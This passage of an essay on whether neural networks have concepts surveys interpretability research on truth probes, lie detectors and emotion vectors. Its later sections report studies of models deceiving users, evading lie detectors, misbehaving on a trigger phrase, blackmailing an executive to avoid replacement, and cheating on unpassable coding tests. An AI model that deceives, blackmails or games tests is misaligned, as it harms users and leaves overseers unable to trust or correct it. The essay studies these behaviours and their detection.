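Neuroscientists use the same idea, which they call representational similarity analysis. For each pair of stimuli, they record how much the two response patterns in a brain region or a model differ, as the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit explains. They can then compare the resulting table with one from another brain, another model or people's judgments.

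Suppose a model's activations, simplified to two numbers each, are (0, 0) for arthritis, (3, 0) for tendinitis and (0, 4) for asthma. Doctors rate how different each pair of these conditions is on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Pair | Distance in the model | Doctors' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Arthritis and tendinitis | 3 | 2 |
| Arthritis and asthma | 4 | 6 |
| Tendinitis and asthma | 5 | 7 |

The distances average 4 and the ratings average 5. Subtracting the averages leaves (−1, 0, 1) and (−3, 1, 2), so the correlation is

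r = (3 + 0 + 2) ÷ √((1 + 0 + 1) × (9 + 1 + 4)) = 5 ÷ √28 ≈ 0.94.

With three pairs, a score this high could easily be luck. A hundred conditions would give 4,950 pairs and a much more serious test.

A perfect similarity score does not show that two systems represent the same thing. Suppose one system stores each patient's age and another stores the number of swollen joints. Ann is 80 and has 8 swollen joints, Bob is 60 and has 6, and Carol is 20 and has 2. The distances between Ann and Bob, Ann and Carol, and Bob and Carol are 20, 60 and 40 in the first system and 2, 6 and 4 in the second, so the correlation between the two sets of distances is exactly 1. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that mistaken inferences about mechanism could explain why comparisons between primate vision and deep networks have produced contradictory findings.

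A twenty-year-old with nine swollen joints would show the difference between these two systems. In other cases, no new example would reveal one. Putnam's Oscar and his double on Twin Earth have WATER concepts with the same neighbours at the same distances, but Oscar's refers to H₂O and his double's to XYZ.

Comparing distances also leaves out what a system does with its states. *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, by Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues, takes this point from computer science. A programmer can store one half as the pair (1, 2) and one third as (1, 3). These pairs are fractions only because the program adds them by the rule (a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd), which gives (5, 6). Another program might use the same pairs as positions on a map and add them entry by entry, which gives (2, 5). The distance between the pairs is the same in both programs. Piantadosi and colleagues therefore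 hold that a concept's meaning comes from the computations on its vector as well as from the geometry.

### How closely a language model matches people

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (PNAS, 2025) makes the most detailed case that language models have human-like concepts. In a reverse-dictionary task, the researchers gave a model some descriptions paired with words, and the model had to supply the word for a new description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". They took the activation the model computed from the new description as its representation of the concept, which avoids the ambiguity of words like "bat".

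Their main model was LLaMA3-70B, an open model that had only been pretrained. It gave exactly the right word 79.5% of the time after one example and 89.5% after 24. To test whether it was just looking up descriptions, the researchers put the test description among the examples with a wrong label, such as a random string. When this was the only example, the model copied the wrong label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word.

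The arrangement of the concepts was also fairly stable. The researchers took the arrangement the model formed after 120 examples as a standard. The arrangement after one example correlated with it at 0.80, and the arrangement after 24 at 0.97. They then used the distances to predict people's judgments, and compared the results with those of FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector:

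| Human judgment | LLaMA3-70B | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| How similar two words are in meaning (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Which of three pictured objects is the odd one out (accuracy) | 52% | 43% |
| Which category an object belongs to, such as animal or food (accuracy) | 91% | 78% |

On the odd-one-out task, guessing would be right a third of the time, and people disagree enough that no method could be expected to exceed about 68%. LLaMA3-70B's score was therefore a little over halfway between these two. The researchers also predicted ratings of objects on 52 scales, such as how fast or how large animals are. The median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82, and the weakest was for the age of clothing.

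Finally, they used the model's representations to predict brain activity in people looking at pictures of the objects. The predictions worked in many visual areas, especially those that respond to categories such as faces and places. This is weaker evidence that the model and people have the same concepts than it may seem, because the researchers fitted a separate linear model for each small volume of brain. Success therefore means that the representations contain information that can be used to predict the response, not that the brain arranges objects in the same way.

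The model did worst on the odd-one-out task when people had chosen by colour or texture. Vectors derived from people's similarity judgments accounted for more of the activity in early visual areas than the model's did. The two sets of vectors differed most in colour, followed by texture and shape.

Qihui Xu and colleagues found a similar gap in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (2025), which compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's. The ratings were most alike on features that involve neither the senses nor movement, less alike on sensory features, and least alike on features involving bodily movement. Models also trained on images were closer to people on visual features. In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Chen Shani and colleagues report that models form broad categories much like people's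 but capture less well how typical an item is of its category, for example that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

These gaps do not show that a text-only model lacks the concept ORANGE. The PNAS researchers compare their result with work on people blind from birth, who learn about colours mostly by inference and whose knowledge of them differs markedly from sighted people's. Few philosophers would deny that a blind person who asks for the orange folder is thinking about orange. The gaps are in the model's conception of orange, and they matter if someone relies on the model to judge which fabrics look alike.

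The researchers themselves raise a more serious reservation, which is that models do not necessarily use these representations when they generate text in the ordinary way. The clinic's model could arrange diseases much as humans do, and use that arrangement when asked for a word that fits a description, but not when writing replies to patients.

### Concepts that people lack

Comparisons with human judgments can only find concepts that people already have. Chess offers a way to look for others, because the program AlphaZero learned the game entirely by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues trained probes to detect human chess concepts, such as king safety and material advantage, in its activations. The probes worked for many of these concepts and generally did better later in training. AlphaZero evidently learned to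 compute much of what chess players pay attention to, although probes alone cannot show that it used this information to choose moves.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues then looked for what the players had missed. They searched for directions that separated the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected. They kept a direction only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn to choose better moves from examples of it, and only if it could be reconstructed better from AlphaZero's own games than from human games. They then gave puzzles based on these directions to four top grandmasters. The grandmasters tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new puzzles. All four did better on the second set.

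With four players and no comparison group, it is hard to tell whether they picked up the concepts or learned to take strange-looking moves more seriously. If they did pick up the concepts, these are no longer beyond human understanding. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By that standard, SMARTPHONE became a human concept only recently, and a grandmaster who learned one of AlphaZero's concepts and could discuss it with a colleague would have made it a human one.

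An older experiment on images found patterns that people would probably never learn to see. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to notice can make a network classify a dog as a cat. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered a set of training pictures in this way and relabelled each one with the network's wrong answer, so the labels looked random to a person. They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered ones. It classified about 63% of them correctly, while guessing among the ten categories would have got 10% right. The new network must have learned from the invisible changes, so these contained patterns that help to tell cats from dogs in ordinary photographs.

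Such a pattern may not amount to a concept. It helps a network sort pictures, as a functional concept proxy would, but the experiment doesn't show that the network can use it for anything else. Freiesleben takes this work as evidence against the idea that networks simply learn our concepts, and thinks they probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accept that networks often rely on concepts that are not obvious to people. But they conjecture that people can understand any general method a network has learned, and say that explaining networks from the inside can't succeed otherwise. The chess experiment gives their conjecture some support. The pictures are harder to reconcile with it, since people can describe how to produce the patterns without being able to recognise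 one.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue that existing words express human concepts and will often fit a machine's concepts badly, so they propose creating new words for them. Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that word's vector until the model responds to the word as intended. People can then use the word in ordinary requests. In their demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made them more varied.

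Both of those words express concepts people already had, so the demonstrations mostly show that people can teach a model a word. It is harder for people to learn a word for one of the model's own concepts. A user could write such a word without being able to tell when it applies, much as Putnam could talk about elms without being able to recognise one. On a causal theory, the user's word might still refer to the right thing, with the model as the expert. But the user would not understand the model any better until someone worked out what the word is useful for.

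### Whether networks converge

Human labels for a network's concepts would be safer if every capable network ended up with the same concepts. Freiesleben attributes to Chris Olah and colleagues the claim that certain tasks require a universal set of concepts. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues defended a related idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks with different designs, data and training tasks are converging on one representation of reality. If they are right, people might also have arrived at their concepts because prediction requires them, rather than because we are born with a sense of which things are similar, as W. V. Quine thought.

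The PNAS researchers also compared more than sixty other language models. Those that supplied the right word over 70% of the time arranged the concepts in similar ways, while those below 50% differed from the rest and from one another. Models whose arrangements were closer to LLaMA3-70B's tended to do better on a range of language and reasoning tasks, with a correlation of 0.83.

These models are all transformers trained to predict text, much of it probably from the same websites, so they could have converged on how people write rather than on how the world is. Huh and colleagues have better evidence because they compared language models with vision models. They found that the more capable language models were more like the vision models, but the match reached only about 0.16 on their main measure, which runs from 0 to 1. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

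How much convergence researchers find also depends on the measure they use. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes the literature as "hopelessly replete with competing methods" for comparing neural systems. A single correlation can also hide differences, since two networks can match closely overall even when a colour is closer to a second colour in one network and to a third in the other.

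Networks that behave alike may also reach their answers differently. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) developed a way to test whether two networks use the same procedure without knowing how either one works. They make variants of each network by altering parts that play no role in the task. If the two networks use the same procedure, one network's activations should be about as close to the other's as to those of its own variants.

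Sun and Toneva tried the test on two families of older language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, whose task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". A score of 1 means that two networks are indistinguishable on the test. The average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the families. Other researchers had already found by hand that the two families use different mechanisms for this task. Sun and Toneva tested procedures, not concepts, but on a theory that identifies concepts by their role, a different procedure could mean a different concept.

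Networks could also become more like one another without becoming more like people. The tiny changes that fool one image classifier often fool others too, which Ilyas and colleagues attribute to different networks learning the same patterns that people cannot see. The evidence suggests that capable models trained on similar data arrange familiar objects in similar ways, and roughly as people do, but it does not show that every good predictor must have the same set of concepts.

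### What a label asserts

When researchers label a feature "wolf", they may mean only that it is active on pictures of wolves in their data. Readers are likely to infer that the network has the concept WOLF and will treat wolves the way people do. Freiesleben mentions networks that tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. On a functional theory, a feature that responds to the snow could still refer to wolves, for the same reason that a response to orange things could refer to basketballs. The label could then be right about what the feature refers to, but anyone who relied on it to predict how the network would classify a wolf on a beach would be wrong.

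Labels are riskiest when no existing word fits the concept. A researcher describing one of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts will use the nearest familiar term, perhaps "king safety", and a chess player will then expect the concept to matter in the positions where king safety usually matters. An arbitrary name with a list of example positions would give the player less information but would not create false expectations.

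For concepts that people do have, a label can be good enough for one purpose and not another. If the clinic's researchers label a feature "paracetamol", they can use it to find every message that mentions the drug under either name, but not to determine whether the model has detected a patient's mistaken belief that she is taking two different drugs.

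## Claims that a model has concepts of truth, deception or emotion

If the clinic's researchers mislabel a painkiller feature, they may misfile some messages. Wrongly labelling a feature "true", "deceptive" or "desperate" could do far more harm, because developers hope to use such features to decide whether they can trust a model. Suppose the clinic's model tells a patient that her arthritis has spread to her thigh muscle. Her doctor wants to know whether the model has a false belief about arthritis or is just agreeing with the patient to please her.

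Finding the concept TRUE or LIE in a model would not show whether the model is lying, because having the concept of a state is different from being in that state. A historian can write about terror while calm, and a toddler can believe that her shoes are red before she has the concept TRUE.

### Probes for truth

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on a language model's activations to tell true statements from false ones, using about 6,000 short statements on six subjects. To check that the probes had found something general, they trained them on five subjects and tested them on the sixth. They considered the results strong enough to title their paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying".

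In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment on Meta's LLaMA 30b, with probes at three layers. They then negated some of the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Tested on | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
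| Negated statements | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated statements, after extra training | 53–60% | 57–63% |

For the last row, they trained new probes on all the original statements, including those whose negations were in the test set, and on negated statements about the other subject.

A probe that ignored the word "not" would give each negation the same answer as the original statement. If it classified 82% of the facts correctly, it would classify roughly 18% of their negations correctly. The actual scores on negated facts lie between that figure and chance, so the probes probably relied partly on something that adding "not" doesn't change. They might have detected whether the words in a sentence usually appear together, as "earth", "orbit" and "sun" do.

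Levinstein and Herrmann expect that more training on negations would produce better probes, but they see a deeper problem. Researchers can train a probe only on statements they can label with confidence, and nearly all the true ones are also commonly believed and easy to check online. A probe might therefore be tracking either of those properties instead of truth. In the clinic's case, a probe that tracked common belief would mark widespread medical mistakes as true.

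Collin Burns and colleagues had tried in 2022 to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and trains a probe to minimise

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the numbers between 0 and 1 that the probe gives to the plain statement and its negation. The first term pushes the two numbers to add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term pushes one of them towards 0, so that the probe can't just answer 0.5 every time. Answers of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.99 and 0.01 give only 0.0001.

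But a probe can get the same low loss by giving 0.99 to every sentence without "not" and 0.01 to every sentence with it. Burns's team adjusted the activations to hide this difference. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method with the same adjustment, the probes usually found the difference anyway. At the last layer, the probes gave plain statements an average of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035. Their accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and 50% is the lowest score the method can get.

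Burns's team had often reached over 80% accuracy on other data, so the method does not always fail. But consistency cannot distinguish truth from other properties. For example, the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed also add up to 1.

### Four conditions for a belief

The same two philosophers later set out what a better probe would have to find. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

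- **Accuracy:** the state marks statements correctly on subjects where the model ought to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it gives consistent marks to a statement, its negation and its paraphrases, and also covers combinations such as "A and B".
- **Uniformity:** researchers can read the state in the same way whether the statement is about cities, numbers or job applicants.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its output.

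Azaria and Mitchell's probes met the accuracy condition on their own data but failed the coherence condition. Burns's method, which starts from one kind of coherence, was not accurate enough on the pairs of statements and negations.

The accuracy condition is a problem for lie detection, since a model that stated a false belief about arthritis would be honest. Herrmann and Levinstein propose finding the state on subjects where models are usually right, then using it to look for false beliefs. This depends on uniformity, and the evidence they cite on that is mildly discouraging. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities seemed to change when the statements were negated, so a model might represent truth separately for different kinds of statement.

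The use condition excludes cases like one that Levinstein and Herrmann invented earlier. Someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market makes accurate forecasts by reversing the uncle's predictions. The forecasts come entirely from the uncle's opinions, but he doesn't believe them or trade on them. A probe could likewise compute the truth from information that the model never uses in that way.

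Marks and Tegmark tested whether a model uses its supposed truth state by changing that state while the model classified statements as true or false. If the model's answers get worse, the state has some influence on them, though perhaps only on the choice between the words "true" and "false". Herrmann and Levinstein describe a more convincing test. Researchers would shift the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, then ask the model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If the model switched to the newspaper, the state would be guiding its advice as a belief would. This test still assumes that the model's goal is to give good advice. A model whose goal was to get its user wet would need the same information about umbrellas, but would use it to give different advice.

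A model could meet all four conditions without having the concept TRUE. The conditions concern states that mark statements about umbrellas or Paris as true, and a thinker can have such states without thinking about truth. To show that a model has the concept, researchers would also need evidence that it can combine TRUE with other concepts. For example, given that everything Ann said is true and that Ann said Bob is ill, the model should be able to use the concept to conclude that Bob is ill.

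### What newer probes have improved

Researchers have since found a likely reason for the failure on negations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes 2024 work showing that a direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes a general truth direction with one that depends on whether the sentence is negated. Adding negated statements to the training data separates the two, so newer probes can do better on coherence. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that the failure may depend more on the model than on the type of probe. If so, the results from LLaMA 30b, a 2023 model, may not carry over to stronger models.

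Researchers can also easily confuse whether an answer is true with whether the instructions require it, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* points out. When a model follows instructions to answer truthfully, the required answer is always the true one, so a probe trained only on such conversations could be tracking either property. When the instructions require the model to deceive, the two answers differ. A probe that tracks the required answer will then do worse than chance at identifying the true one, and the model may seem to have lost track of the truth. The paper's remedy is to train the probe on both kinds of conversation when labelled examples of deception exist.

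Better training data can help a probe meet the conditions of accuracy, coherence and uniformity, but only an intervention like the one with the umbrella can show that the model uses the state.

### Text about lying, and lying

A truth probe and the model's own answer sometimes disagree, and the probe is more often right. Some researchers concluded from this that models lie, but *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) found other explanations. In many cases the probe was only better calibrated on uncertain answers, meaning its probabilities matched more closely how often it was right. In others, the probe was more accurate on some questions and the model's answers were more accurate on others.

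On the standard philosophical definitions, lying is asserting something one does not believe, and deceiving is intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that novelists, actors and people who are mistaken produce falsehoods without lying.

Suppose the clinic's researchers find a feature that is active on passages about con artists and false alibis. It may well belong to the concept LIE, since the model has to recognise lies to follow such stories. But there is no particular reason for it to be active when the model misleads a patient about a dose, because that reply is about tablets, not lying. A monitor that relied on this feature could therefore miss the misleading reply, and it would probably flag an honest reply to a patient whose insurer had lied to her.

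Anthropic's researchers gave the label "sycophancy" to a feature that was active when their model flattered people. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the feature may reflect a tendency in the model's behaviour rather than a concept of sycophancy, since people can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy or even having the concept.

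A probe that scores very well at separating "honest" from "deceptive" conversations may be detecting the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a control in which the researchers inserted responses that stated no answer, so none was more of a lie than another. The probes still distinguished between the instructions the model had received.

*Did you lie?*, a study posted on LessWrong in 2026, comes closest to separating the two. A proper test of a lie detector requires a model that demonstrably believes the opposite of what it says. The researchers judged that most existing test models did not meet this standard, so they trained 13 of their own. As evidence of this belief, they used the reasoning the models wrote before answering, and they checked that the behaviour carried over to situations unlike those in training. Detectors did better on more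 capable models when a prompt told the models to lie. When models had been trained to lie, every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse.

The drop is what one would expect if the detectors had been picking up the instruction to lie. But training could also have changed how the models represent the statements they lie about, so the drop does not prove that the detectors had never detected lies. The evidence about belief has a weakness too, because a model's written reasoning, as Chalmers notes, often misdescribes how it reached its answer. The researchers conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims that a model is lying, though they may be useful alongside other tools.

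*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests for the same problem by varying the kind of lie. It trains a probe on conversations in which a model either answers honestly or follows an instruction to deceive, then scores the probe on three other kinds of lying. In one, a user states a harmful purpose and the model pretends not to know the answer. Developers may not want to prevent lies like that. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about a model that withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and sends them to emergency care.

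Even a perfect lie detector would miss deception that uses only true statements. If a patient asks whether she can drink while taking a drug and the model replies that many people do, the reply may be true and still leave her with a false belief. In that case, a truth probe working as intended would mark the reply as true. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some reliably mislead in this way.

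Deception also requires an intention, which is harder to find than a belief. Smith and Chughtai (2025) discuss models that researchers trained to misbehave only when a certain phrase appears. Such a model might be following a strategy or showing something more like a conditioned reflex. Telling these apart requires claims about the model's beliefs and goals, which they think is difficult at best, and for current models there may be no determinate answer. Researchers could drop the requirement of intention and call a model deceptive whenever its answers predictably mislead people. That would be easier to measure, but it defines deception by behaviour and its effects, and researchers who look for deception inside a model usually mean more than that.

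### Steering a model with emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues provide much stronger evidence that a model uses emotion concepts. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They also removed patterns prominent in emotionally neutral text. This gave one direction per emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

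In one experiment, the model chose between pairs of activities, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. The researchers turned its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that used to win half its comparisons with a rival would win about 77% of them with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added.

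Two other experiments concerned misconduct. In the first, the model played a company's email assistant that was about to be replaced, and it discovered that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers used an early version of the model because the finished one too often recognised the situation as a test. In the second, the model was asked to write code to pass a set of tests, but no honest solution could pass them all.

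| Experiment | Vector | Steering strength | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | None | 0 | 22% |
| Blackmail | Desperate | +0.05 | 72% |
| Blackmail | Desperate | −0.05 | 0% |
| Blackmail | Calm | +0.05 | 0% |
| Blackmail | Calm | −0.05 | 66% |
| Cheating on code | Desperate | −0.1 to +0.1 | Rises from about 5% to 70% |
| Cheating on code | Calm | −0.1 to +0.1 | Falls from about 65% to 10% |

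A strength of 0.05 means that the added vector is 5% as long as a typical activation. Both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effects did not depend only on whether the emotion was positive or negative. "Angry" increased blackmail at low strength, but at high strength the model tended to expose the affair to the whole company, which removed its leverage.

Steering can push a model into states it would never enter by itself, so these rates do not show what causes blackmail in an unmodified model. The researchers also ran six versions of the blackmail scenario 50 times each without steering. The versions that produced more blackmail tended to activate "desperate" more and "calm" less. Six versions are not many, but the pattern agrees with the steering results.

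The label "desperate" is less certain. The vector makes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely as well as "desperate", so it might represent pressure to act before time or money runs out. Researchers could distinguish these two interpretations by testing the vector on text about cheerful people in a hurry and text about people in despair who have nothing left to try.

In some simple tests, the vectors also reflect how concepts are combined. If a user reports *not* feeling an emotion, the vector for that emotion is active in early layers but nearly inactive in later ones. If a text describes one friend as calm and another as anxious, a later mention of the calm friend activates the "calm" vector again. The model thus represents who feels what, which is part of what the generality constraint requires.

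### FEAR and being afraid

In one of the researchers' examples, a user writes that he feels great after taking Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector is more active in later layers if the dose is 8,000 milligrams, which could kill him, than if it is 1,000. The user is cheerful, not terrified, so the model seems to be applying a concept to his situation, much as a doctor who read the message would find it frightening.

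The vector can therefore be active when nobody in the conversation is afraid, or because a character in a story is afraid. The researchers found one set of representations for the emotions of whoever is currently speaking and a nearly unrelated set for those of the other speaker, but none specific to the chatbot. If the "afraid" vector becomes active while the chatbot is speaking, the model may be writing the part of someone who is afraid.

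People's fear usually lasts for a while, so the researchers also looked for an emotional state that persists through a conversation. They trained a probe on dialogues in which characters had one of 15 emotions, which the characters sometimes hid or had no occasion to show. The probe correctly identified the hidden emotions 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when the researchers ran it on ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little emotional content, and they suspected that the probe had learned quirks of the training dialogues. They did not find a lasting emotional state. They add that a transformer can look back at earlier text, so it might keep track of an emotion without such a state.

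Sofroniew and colleagues say that the model has "functional emotions", meaning that its representations of emotion concepts lead it to act much as a person with those emotions might. They do not claim that it feels anything. Whether that amounts to fear depends on what fear is. If fear is a state of the body or an experience, the steering results do not show that the model is afraid. Someone who thinks fear is whatever plays a certain role in behaviour can treat the results as some evidence that it is, but would still have to explain why the same vector responds when other people are in danger.

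The difference may not matter much for safety. Developers could use the "desperate" vector to decide when a person should check what a model is doing, and in some of the coding runs they would have learned something from it that was not in the text. With the vector at +0.05, the model cheated every time on one task, and its written reasoning in the example given showed no sign of desperation.

### From concepts to attitudes

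Chalmers argues that safety researchers need to know more than which concepts are active in a model. If KILL and HUMANS are both active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Researchers therefore need to know which proposition, or complete thought, the concepts form. They also need to know the model's attitude to that proposition. A model that represents a certain group being refused loans might believe that this happens, suppose it for the sake of argument, or have it as a goal.

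Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for the attempt to find attitudes such as belief and desire in an AI system. Its ultimate aim is a "thought log", a running record of these attitudes. An entry for a chess program might record that the program judges a certain queen move 80% likely to win and has the goal of making that move.

Such a log would need to distinguish a system's goals from its representations of how things are. For example, a thermostat may represent the room as being at 60 degrees and aim for 70. A probe that read only "60" and "70" would not show which is the goal. To identify it, researchers would have to see that the thermostat turns on the heating to bring the room to 70. Chalmers allows that a thermostat may have no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense. He uses the term "generalized propositional attitudes" so that researchers can study a machine's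 goals and models of the world without first deciding whether it has beliefs or desires in that sense.

Current methods do only part of this. Jiahai Feng and colleagues read whole propositions, such as "Greg lives in Italy", from a model's activations by using the tags that bind names to attributes. Their method needs a list of names and countries in advance, and it finds only what the model represents as true, not its goals. Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as someone with that belief would. But given "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower", so the new belief, if it was one, did not meet the coherence condition very well.

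Sparse autoencoders have a similar limit. They can find a feature for arthritis and perhaps one for muscles, but both features would be active whether or not the model believes that arthritis can occur in muscles, which is what the clinic's doctor wants to know.

### Whether beliefs need internal evidence

Some philosophers think researchers can find out what a model believes without looking inside it. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. Interpretationists reach a similar position because they hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour, and that its internal states are not directly relevant.

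Herrmann and Levinstein concede that many accounts of belief require no internal representation, but they give a practical reason to look for one. Economists find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model can't collect winnings and may not care about money. Researchers have much less behaviour to study in models than in people, and much better access to what happens inside. This argument was more persuasive when models only wrote text. Some of the conversations that Sofroniew and colleagues studied come from models that write code or operate software for long stretches, and these models provide far more behaviour to interpret.

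A better reply is that interpretationism is a theory of what beliefs are, and something can be evidence of a belief without being part of it. Even if a belief is only a disposition to act in certain ways, an internal state that reliably predicts those actions is evidence of the belief. Such evidence is most useful when the behaviour so far fits two interpretations. The clinic's model might have told the patient that her arthritis had spread because it believed this, or because it aimed to agree with her. An interpretationist would want to see what the model tells a doctor about the same symptoms, and whether it still agrees when another patient says that arthritis never affects muscles. If the researchers couldn't run those conversations before the reply went out, a state that met the four conditions would be the best evidence they had.
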